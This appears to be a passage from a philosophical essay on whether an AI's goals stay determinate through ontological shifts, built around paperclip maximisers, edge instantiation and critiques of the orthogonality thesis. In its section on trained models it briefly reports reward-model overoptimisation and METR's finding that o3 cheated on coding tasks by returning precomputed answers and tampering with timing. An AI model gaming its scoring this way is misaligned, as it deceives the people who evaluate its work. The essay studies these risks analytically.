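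The million loops in plan C are a predictable result of the agent's goal. Smaller clips use less metal, so an agent that wants as many as possible will make them as small as its goal allows. If its designers add a rule that a paperclip must be at least 1.5 centimetres long, the best plan is to make every clip exactly 1.5 centimetres long. Wherever they draw the line, the agent will make its clips just inside it, and anyone who would have drawn the line slightly higher will think that none of them count.

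Arbital's article *Edge instantiation* describes how an agent that looks for the highest-scoring way to achieve something tends to find an extreme case, which may look strange to people or not look like the intended thing at all. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested giving machines the goal of making people smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling faces. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, replied that such a machine would fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces, because making them smaller would let it make more of them.

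The article credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the explanation that a program maximising one quantity tends to push unconstrained quantities to extremes. The article therefore argues that the trouble is more than ambiguity. A machine that chose at random among everything that might count as a smile would sometimes make an odd choice, but a maximiser does so systematically because the odd cases score highest.

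An agent could run into undecided cases without any ontological shift, because our concepts developed around the things people normally make and meet. A plan that produces vastly more paperclips than anyone has made is likely to be unusual in other ways too, such as the size of the clips or what they can be used for. To reach such cases, the agent only needs better tools or a wider choice of plans. According to *Edge instantiation*, a machine might make people happy while it is weak, because it has no other way to produce smiles, and then switch to making microscopic faces once it can build them. This could happen even if its ontology had included very small faces all along.

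However, extreme cases are not always undecided. In another of the article's examples, someone tells a machine to fill a cauldron and it floods the workplace. The cauldron is clearly full, so the machine has achieved the stated goal, but it has ignored everything else the person cared about. A more precise definition of "full" would not have prevented the flood.

The danger also depends on the words "as many as possible". If the goal were to make at least 100 paperclips, only plan A would achieve it on every sharpening. An agent with this goal could ignore the undecided cases and make 100 ordinary clips. Many human goals work this way. Someone who needs a paperclip can take an ordinary one from the drawer without deciding whether microscopic loops count as paperclips.

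Setting a limit does not remove every risk. *Edge instantiation* describes a machine that scores 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. The machine might build extra machines to keep refilling the cauldron, because this would raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. Similarly, an agent that wanted to be certain of having 100 paperclips might go to great lengths to make and guard them. That would be dangerous, but the agent would have no reason to prefer microscopic loops to ordinary clips.

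### Evidence from trained models

Experiments with language models show that hard optimisation can exploit flaws in a specification. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a "gold" model to stand in for human judgement. They trained smaller models to predict its scores, then optimised a language model's answers to score well on one of these smaller models. At first, the answers' scores rose on both models. With more optimisation, the smaller model's scores kept rising, but the gold model's scores levelled off and then fell.

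This supports the claim that searching for high scores leads to the cases where a specification is least reliable. But the gold model gave every answer a definite score, so the experiment involved error rather than indeterminacy. If an agent's goal leaves a case undecided, that case has no gold standard to depart from.

Later models have found more inventive ways to score well. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated on some of its programming tasks. When METR asked it to make a program run faster, o3 found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already calculated, and interfered with the timing. METR also asked the model whether the user had wanted such behaviour, and it answered no every time, so this was not an undecided case either. Both examples make it more plausible that a powerful agent would exploit a real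 gap in its goal, but neither shows an agent doing so.

### Filling the gap by decree

Designers can try to fill the gaps before they switch the agent on. Hart warns against doing too much of this with laws. Lawmakers could pick a few features of ordinary cars and declare that anything with those features is a vehicle, whatever the consequences. The rule would become more predictable, but they would be deciding future cases "in the dark" and might ban things they would have wanted to allow.

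If the agent is a maximiser, each new rule also creates a new edge. If the designers set a minimum size for paperclips, the agent may save metal by making the wire so thin that the clips snap when used. If they then set a minimum strength, it can look for savings elsewhere. In *Edge instantiation*, the person with the flooded workplace orders the machine to move no more than 50 kilograms of material. The machine stays within the limit by building other machines, which flood the workplace again.

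Hart thinks that fixed rules work well in some areas. People can ban killing in advance because very few circumstances make them think differently about it, and the exceptions, such as self-defence, are fairly easy to state. It also hardly matters which side of the road people drive on, as long as there is a clear rule. Some gaps in an agent's goal may be like the choice of which side to drive on. For example, if a paperclip company doesn't care whether its machine counts binder clips as paperclips, its designers can simply choose.

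Hart describes two other methods for cases that vary too much for a fixed rule. A legislature can set a general standard, such as a fair price, and leave an official body to work out what it requires in each industry. Or it can require people to take reasonable care and let the courts decide afterwards whether they did. An agent could likewise stop and ask its designers whenever it met an undecided case, so that they could decide with the actual case in front of them, as Hart recommends. But the agent would have to recognise that the case was undecided, and it would need a reason to ask before making a million loops.

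### Filling the gap by coherence

Petersen thinks an agent could fill the gaps in its own goal by reasoning. The obvious objection is what he calls Hume's dilemma. If an agent changes its final goal for a reason, it must be judging that goal by some further standard, which was its real final goal all along. If it changes the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent has learned nothing.

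Petersen answers with specificationism, the view that some practical reasoning makes an overly abstract aim, such as happiness, more specific. The more specific aim is neither a new final goal nor just a means to the old one. He suggests that the standard for this reasoning is coherence, or how well the agent's beliefs and aims fit together. Coherence can guide the agent's choices, but he thinks it is too formal to count as a goal itself.

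Coherence rules out some ways of filling a gap, such as a goal that both requires and forbids paperclips shorter than 20 nanometres. But an agent could consistently either count microscopic loops as paperclips or exclude them, so any reason to favour ordinary clips has to come from something other than coherence.

Petersen thinks the agent's relationship to other agents could do this. He uses the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when the day comes, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen takes this to show that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. An agent that counted loops on Mondays but not on Tuesdays would be in a similar position.

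He argues that, for software, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant that carries on the same project. The agent therefore has to see itself as part of a chain of agents that share a goal. The chain also extends back to the agent's designers, and the agent can guess why they wanted paperclips. It will then fill the gaps in its goal in a way they would recognise, and try to make *useful* paperclips. If it extends the same reasoning to everyone else's goals, it might even become ethical.

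The argument is weakest where it extends cooperation backward, from the agent's future selves to its designers. A paperclip maximiser has a reason to cooperate with its future selves because they will make more paperclips. It has no reason of this kind to serve the purposes of its designers, whose work is already done. It might understand exactly why they wanted paperclips and still not care. Petersen could answer that an agent with an unfinished goal needs some way to finish it, and that its designers' purposes are the most relevant evidence it has. But this would give the agent a reason to serve those purposes only if it already wanted to be faithful to its designers.

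The agent's choice also depends heavily on how it carries out the reasoning. Petersen describes one possible model, a proposal in which the agent considers many possible utility functions, estimates how likely each is to be right, and acts on their average, weighted by those probabilities. In the four-plan example, an agent that averaged the scores this way would make the loops unless it was almost certain that they did not count.

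Petersen puts the chance that a superintelligent machine would automatically be ethical at about 30%. He also allows an exception to his argument for goals so simple that the machine would not need to learn them, such as a paperclip goal written in exact technical terms.

### Filling the gap little by little

An agent might also fill a gap without noticing that it has decided anything. In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues (2018) distinguish two ways learning can change what an agent pursues. In motivation drift, the agent's preferences change, as when someone learns to like mushrooms. In representation drift, its preferences stay the same but its categories change. For example, someone who wants to protect pets might come to count cows as pets and start protecting them too.

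This change does not require an ontological shift, because the person knew about cows and pets from the start. It isn't obviously a sharpening either. Most people would say an ordinary dairy cow is clearly not a pet, so counting all cows as pets reverses a settled case. Representation drift can therefore replace a goal concept as well as fill its gaps, and an agent that changed its categories gradually might not be able to tell whether it had replaced the concept or filled a gap.

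Williams's theory suggests how small steps could lead an agent a long way. He considers 99 borderline shades between red and orange, with 100 possible places to draw the line. Someone classifies the shades one by one, starting at the red end. Each time they call a shade red, they rule out one possible line. After 90 answers of "red", only ten lines are left, and the next shade counts as red on nine of them. So there is a 90% chance that the person will call it red too, although it is nearly orange.

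The same arithmetic applies to an agent that makes paperclips a little smaller every day. If there are 99 borderline sizes and the agent has counted the 90 largest as paperclips, it has a 90% chance of counting the next one. If it had instead started with the smallest size and rejected every size below that one, it would have a 91 in 92 chance of rejecting it. Most agents that started with the largest size would stop earlier, since the chance of counting all of the first 90 is only 10%. But this assumes that the agent has no preference about where to stop, and a maximiser would benefit from every further step because it could make more clips if they were smaller.

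Herd and colleagues think giving an agent fixed goals makes representation drift harder to deal with. In people, a subgoal often becomes valuable in its own right. They take an example from Pärnpuu of a Christian who loses his faith but goes on helping the poor because he has come to care about it directly. An agent with a fixed goal that couldn't form such attachments would avoid motivation drift, but a change in one important category could redirect everything it does. Letting it form attachments as people do would make this less likely, but its preferences could then drift as people's do.

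Telling the agent to check with people first is only a partial remedy, because the agent has to interpret that instruction too. Herd and colleagues give the example "Check with me before you do anything I might not like". As the agent learns, it may change its mind about what counts as checking or who "me" is.

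## Does earlier indeterminacy weaken or strengthen the argument that goals dissolve?

An agent with gaps in its goal can still reject some plans and pursue others. If a gap appears after an ontological shift, that alone does not show that the agent has lost its goal. Set out in steps, the reply to the dissolution thesis is:

1. Agents already have goals whose concepts leave some cases undecided.
2. They can pursue those goals anyway, at least where every sharpening agrees.
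3. An ontological shift brings more undecided cases of the same kind.
4. So a shift does not remove a goal just by bringing undecided cases.

The reply blocks only the inference from "the goal contains no rule for carrying its concepts across" to "the goal has no determinate content". A shift might still destroy a goal in some other way, or the agent might decide the new cases in ways its designers would hate. Defenders of stable goals should concentrate on rebutting that inference, because it is hard to deny that goals depend on an ontology or that intelligent agents will replace theirs. Critics should contest the claim that a shift only brings more cases of the same kind. They could argue that a major shift affects far more than a few odd-looking clips, or that it distorts cases that used to be clear.

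### Are goals vague or only graded?

Someone could also deny that ordinary goals have undecided cases. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, hold that many ordinary projects are vague. For example, a person writing a book wants it to be good enough and to finish it in a reasonable time, and neither standard has a sharp boundary. The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) expresses doubt that any of our projects are like this. It describes aiming at a vague level of sufficiency as strange, and treats the interest in avoiding pain as merely graded, with no threshold that could be vague if less pain is always better.

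Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, separates two kinds of desire in a similar way. Binary desires are either satisfied or not, like the desire to visit Churchill, Manitoba, and see the polar bears. Essentially comparative desires only rank outcomes, like a preference for seeing larger mammals over smaller ones. A binary desire can be vague. For example, a shepherd may want to build a cairn, a heap of stones that marks a trail, but there is no exact minimum number of stones in a cairn.

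The paperclip goal is a mixture of the two. More clips are always better, but the agent has to decide which objects are clips before it can count them. It could count a doubtful object as a fraction of a clip, but the concept doesn't determine whether a microscopic loop is worth half an ordinary clip or a billionth of one, so the goal would still be indeterminate.

### Gaps at the edge and gaps through the middle

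How much a gap in a goal concept matters depends on where it falls. Suppose each of an agent's plans produces some ordinary clips and some doubtful objects, and the doubtful objects never amount to more than 1% of the ordinary clips. Then a plan that makes over 1% more ordinary clips than another is better whether or not the doubtful objects count as clips. The ranking of two plans can be unsettled only when their numbers of ordinary clips are within 1% of each other.

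Suppose an agent has the goal of collecting as much jade as possible, and learns that what it calls jade is two minerals. One plan would yield 100 kilograms of nephrite and another 60 kilograms of jadeite. The first is better if "jade" covers both minerals or only nephrite, and the second is better if it covers only jadeite. The agent can still prefer a plan that yields more of both, but many of its other choices now depend on what "jade" covers, which its goal does not specify.

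The critics' argument needs changes of ontology that cast doubt on ordinary cases. Learning that steel consists of atoms, and that atoms have nuclei, did not make it doubtful whether ordinary paperclips were paperclips. Quantum mechanics is a harder case. On one interpretation, the world keeps splitting into branches, each with its own weight, and every possible outcome happens in some branch. A plan would then produce different numbers of paperclips in different branches.

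Suppose a quantum event is about to split the world into two branches, with weights of 0.01 and 0.99. One plan makes 10 clips in both branches. The other makes 100 clips in the first branch and none in the second. If the agent adds up the clips, the second plan wins 100 to 20. If it first multiplies each branch's clips by the branch's weight, the first plan wins 10 to 1.

Before the shift, the agent would have treated the weights as probabilities and chosen the first plan. Only the weighted count agrees with that choice, so the simple total is not a sharpening of the original goal. Even a change of ontology that affects every ordinary clip can therefore leave the goal's central cases unchanged, if one translation preserves the old rankings and its rivals do not. A critic could object that a preference about risks is not a preference about how to count clips that all exist. If so, the old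 choices would not determine which count to use.

A powerful maximiser could also turn a small gap into a large one by filling the world with microscopic loops. That is a reason to fear maximisers, but it isn't evidence that goals dissolve, because it could happen without any ontological shift.

### Goals that nothing can satisfy

A change of ontology can also leave a goal definite but empty. In Tegmark's example, an AI wants to get souls into heaven. Once the AI is certain that souls don't exist, all its options are equally good.

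But the AI may not be certain that souls don't exist. An early reply to Tegmark pointed out that the AI might base most of its actions on unlikely scenarios in which hidden souls exist. Suppose it assigns probability *p* to souls existing, and a plan would get *n* of them into heaven if they did. The plan's expected value is *pn*. Since *p* is the same for every plan, it doesn't affect which plan is best. An AI that gave souls a one in a billion chance of existing would keep trying to increase church attendance, as long as it had no other goal and still believed that attendance would help any souls there were. Its goal would not have changed, though most people would find its behaviour absurd.

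More evidence could raise or lower *p*, but no evidence would settle whether an undecided object is a paperclip. Tegmark's example therefore shows that a goal can become hopeless, not that it can lose its content. The word "paperclip" is also unlikely to turn out to refer to nothing, as "soul" might, because paperclips are easy to find. Even if an agent came to believe that only particles exist, and not the things they make up, the particles would still be arranged as before, and the agent could count those arrangements instead.

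### Did "any final goal" ever name a sharp target?

Critics can use the reply's premise, that ordinary goals always have undecided cases, against the orthogonality thesis. Arbital states the thesis as the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist "pursuing any kind of goal". If the premise is right, "make as many paperclips as possible" always picked out a family of utility functions, one for each way of making the goal precise, so the agent never had a precise target to keep. One commenter on Tegmark's essay came close to this view, arguing that an old utility function can be reinterpreted in terms of the new physics in several ways and that nothing forces the agent to choose any particular one. The commenter concluded that, strictly speaking, the function never specified which actions were better, except relative to an interpretation.

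Earlier indeterminacy also limits Bostrom's argument that agents will protect their goals. A paperclip maximiser has a reason to prevent any change to its goal that would lead to fewer paperclips. But suppose a change would make it count tiny clips as paperclips, and its present goal doesn't settle whether they are. It may then be indeterminate whether the change would lead to more paperclips or fewer, so the agent has no clear reason to resist. Bostrom's argument therefore supports the stability of only the settled part of a goal.

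The orthogonality thesis can survive these concessions because it needs a wide range of goals, not sharp ones. People of any height can have any hair colour, even though there is no exact boundary between blond and brown. Likewise, a very intelligent agent might have any goal in the paperclip family or the diamond family, and the two families are very different. One participant in an online debate about the thesis imagines someone who tries in good faith to keep making diamonds while becoming smarter and smarter. This person would go through ontological crises but could still end up doing any of many very different things with the universe.

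The range of possible goals could stay wide even if a change of ontology destroyed the old goal completely. If the agent kept acting, it would have to pursue something in its new ontology, which might contain as many things to pursue as the old one.

The effect of undecided cases depends on which version of the orthogonality thesis is meant. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people confuse a modest claim about what is theoretically possible with the stronger claim that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation. Undecided cases don't threaten the modest claim, but they make the stronger one harder to defend because they give an agent's reasoning some room to shape its goal.

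### When every sharpening is bad for people

The danger may be the same whichever sharpening of "paperclip" the machine adopts. A machine that counts only steel clips that can hold paper will need metal, energy and space, and so will one that counts microscopic loops. If every sharpening would lead the machine to take what people need, we can know that the goal is dangerous without settling what a paperclip is. One possible exception is a sharpening on which an object is a paperclip only while someone can use it, which would give the machine a reason to keep some users alive, though not to treat them well.

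Whether a machine would take what people need is a separate question. *Instrumental Convergence?* examines Bostrom's argument that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, and concludes that the biases it finds give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence is likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

Gaps in meaning may do more harm to goals that designers hope will be safe. Two ways of making "paperclip" precise may be equally bad for people, but two ways of making "protect humans" precise can differ enormously in their effects on people. If copied minds count as human, a machine might copy everyone, let their bodies die, and conclude that it had protected them. If copied minds don't count, it might delete millions of them to free up a computer.

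### Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis

In her 2024 essay, Taylor rejects both the strong orthogonality thesis and its opposite, which she calls the diagonality thesis and which says that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She holds instead that goals are *oblique*, meaning that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading all agents to the same ones. She guesses, very roughly, that intelligence and values are only three degrees apart, which is almost diagonal, though she says it is unclear exactly what this number measures. She still finds it plausible that something like a paperclip maximiser could exist, and counts this against complete convergence.

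One of Taylor's models is logical induction, an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it finds proofs. Some statements are undecidable, so the axioms neither prove nor refute them. In the long run, the algorithm can give such a statement any of a range of probabilities, but it keeps adjusting them to fit its other probabilities. An agent might treat the undecided cases of a goal concept similarly. It could count tiny clips as paperclips or exclude them, but its decision should fit its decisions about broken and simulated clips. Taylor expects questions about what counts as a paperclip to come up eventually, and thinks the answers will probably depend on the agent's starting assumptions and its later reflection. So far, this is compatible with the reply to the dissolution thesis.

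Taylor disagrees with the reply about what new physics does to old concepts. In the ideal case, the new ontology keeps the old one's structure and adds detail, like a floor plan that shows the same rooms with the furniture added. An agent could then easily carry its goal across using a structure-preserving map, called a homomorphism. Taylor thinks past changes in physics were more like finding out that a house has extra rooms and that its doors lead to different places than you thought. You have to warp the old floor plan to line it up with the new one. An agent could measure the warping and choose the translation with the least, much as de Blanc's program does, but Taylor thinks the choice of measure looks more like a preference than a requirement of rationality.

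If she is right, a shift can disturb clear cases as well as add borderline ones. Relativity is one of her examples of warping, and a rule about the length of paperclips shows how it might affect a goal. Suppose a paperclip has to be at least 1.5 centimetres long. In Newton's physics, a clip of 1.6 centimetres passes. In relativity, length depends on the frame of reference. For an observer whom the clip passes lengthwise at half the speed of light, it measures

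1.6 × √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 1.39 centimetres,

so it fails. Yet for a clip in a car travelling at 30 metres per second, the difference is about five parts in a thousand trillion. Measuring every clip at rest would also keep the old answers for all the clips that people have ever sorted.

This pattern is fairly general. A new physical theory has to explain why the old one worked, so the two usually agree closely in the conditions where people had tested the old one. People developed most of their goal concepts in similar conditions, so warping should be slight for most settled cases and greater for cases far from ordinary experience. Taylor's point is therefore a weak objection to a stable paperclip goal in a factory, but a stronger one to a goal for the whole universe. Taylor suggests having preferences about the near term and modest increases in intelligence, without expecting them to extend into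 a distant future with many ontological shifts.

### The cost of keeping a concept

The 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* also accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, but it denies that we should expect a self-improving AI to stay bound to a "semantically thin" goal that emerged in training. Such an AI would have to keep translating between its physics and a "leaky" everyday concept of bent wire. People do this well enough to order paperclips online, but the essay argues that in a struggle for the resources of the universe, the extra work might cause the AI to lose to rivals that pursue intelligence and power directly.

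The argument depends on how much translation slows an agent's growth, and the essay gives no estimate. Suppose two agents each start with a kilogram of matter and keep doubling what they control. The ordinary matter in the observable universe has a mass of roughly 10⁵³ kilograms, which allows about 176 doublings. If translation slowed one agent's growth by 0.1%, it would have 89% as much matter as its rival after the rival's 176th doubling. With a 10% slowdown, it would have about one 200,000th as much. This calculation ignores conflict, where even a small lead might be decisive.

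Gaps in an agent's goal could make it easier to translate into a new ontology. If the goal leaves several sharpenings open, the agent could adopt the one that is easiest to express in the new ontology, such as a particular arrangement of iron atoms. In this respect, earlier indeterminacy would help a paperclip maximiser survive.

One commenter on the essay objected that nobody thinks keeping a goal is effortless, since the care it takes is central to the view that alignment is hard. Another pointed out that the orthogonality thesis is about which minds someone could design, not which would win a competition. A third argued that people keep their goals through ontological shifts with little trouble. For example, physics students don't usually change their taste in art or stop having sex after learning quantum mechanics.

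The essay's author replied that a college course does not make students orders of magnitude smarter. The commenter objected that the essay claims intelligence changes goals by changing ontologies, and the students' ontologies had changed. If only a huge increase in intelligence would change their goals, the commenter argued, the cause might be the increase itself rather than the change in ontology.

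The students are limited evidence because they keep using their everyday ontology alongside the new one. An agent that replaced its ontology completely might fare worse. Another commenter observed that gaining or losing belief in an all-powerful God can greatly change people's goals, and expected shifts in beliefs about personal identity to matter more than discoveries about solid objects. This fits the difference between gaps at the edge of a concept and gaps through its middle. Quantum mechanics leaves most judgements about food, friends and paintings unchanged, but someone who wants to obey God cannot pursue that goal as before after ceasing to believe in God.

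The essay treats the crux as the possibility that one AI wins early and eliminates all competition. It argues that this AI would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and anticipate new threats, so it would still be under pressure to become more intelligent. But an AI can seek intelligence for those purposes and still want paperclips for their own sake. The essay also lists evidence that would count against it, including increasingly capable models that kept their literal training targets through major ontological shifts.

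### Small steps that add up

A goal might survive each shift and still end up far from where it started. The philosopher Warren Quinn devised a puzzle with this structure. In the version that Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss, a woman wears a device that can give her a constant electric shock. She gets $100,000 each time she turns it up by one setting, but she can never turn it down. She cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each increase seems worth the money. But if she always accepts, she will end up in unbearable pain and would gladly give back all the money to be free of it.

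Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that a pattern of actions can be irrational even if none of the individual actions is. If you need milk and have passed six of the seven shops on your way home, you have to stop at the seventh. But someone writing a book never reaches a moment when they must either type or fail to finish, because they only have to write enough over the whole period.

Elson thinks some step in such a series must be wrong, although it may be indeterminate or unknowable which one. He imagines a shepherd who needs exactly 15 stones for a cairn, takes half an hour to move each, and has ten hours before nightfall. The shepherd can watch television for two and a half hours, but then has to start work. If "cairn" is vague, the shepherd still has to start at some point, but nobody can say exactly when it becomes too late.

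Suppose an agent goes through a hundred ontological shifts and compares each version of its goal only with the previous one. If each shift preserved 99% of the remaining original rankings, only about 37% of the original rankings would survive all hundred (0.99¹⁰⁰). On Tenenbaum and Raffman's view, there might be no particular shift at which the agent went wrong, whereas on Elson's view there would be such a shift, but perhaps nobody could identify it. An overseer who also compared only successive versions might approve every change.

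The problem gets worse if each step also changes the standard for judging the next. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. He might accept five pills, confident that he will still be a pacifist with 95% of his original reluctance. But after those five, he cares slightly less about pacifism and is willing to go down to 90%. If this continues, he ends up killing people. The proposed remedy is to commit to a limit in advance, for example by arranging for a friend to destroy everything he treasures if he ever takes a sixth pill.

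An agent could use its settled cases as a similar limit. It might keep samples of ordinary paperclips and of things that are clearly not paperclips, and require every new version of its goal to classify them correctly. Comparing each version with the original samples would prevent small errors from building up in those cases. Critics could reply that the samples do not determine which similarities matter, so the agent would still have to classify everything else by whatever similarities its new ontology recognised.

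A paperclip maximiser would have a reason to set such a limit, because it could foresee that unchecked changes might lead to fewer paperclips. It would have no similar reason to protect its undecided cases, where its goal does not favour one answer over another. Deciding those cases could eventually lead it from steel clips to microscopic loops without reversing any case the original concept had settled.
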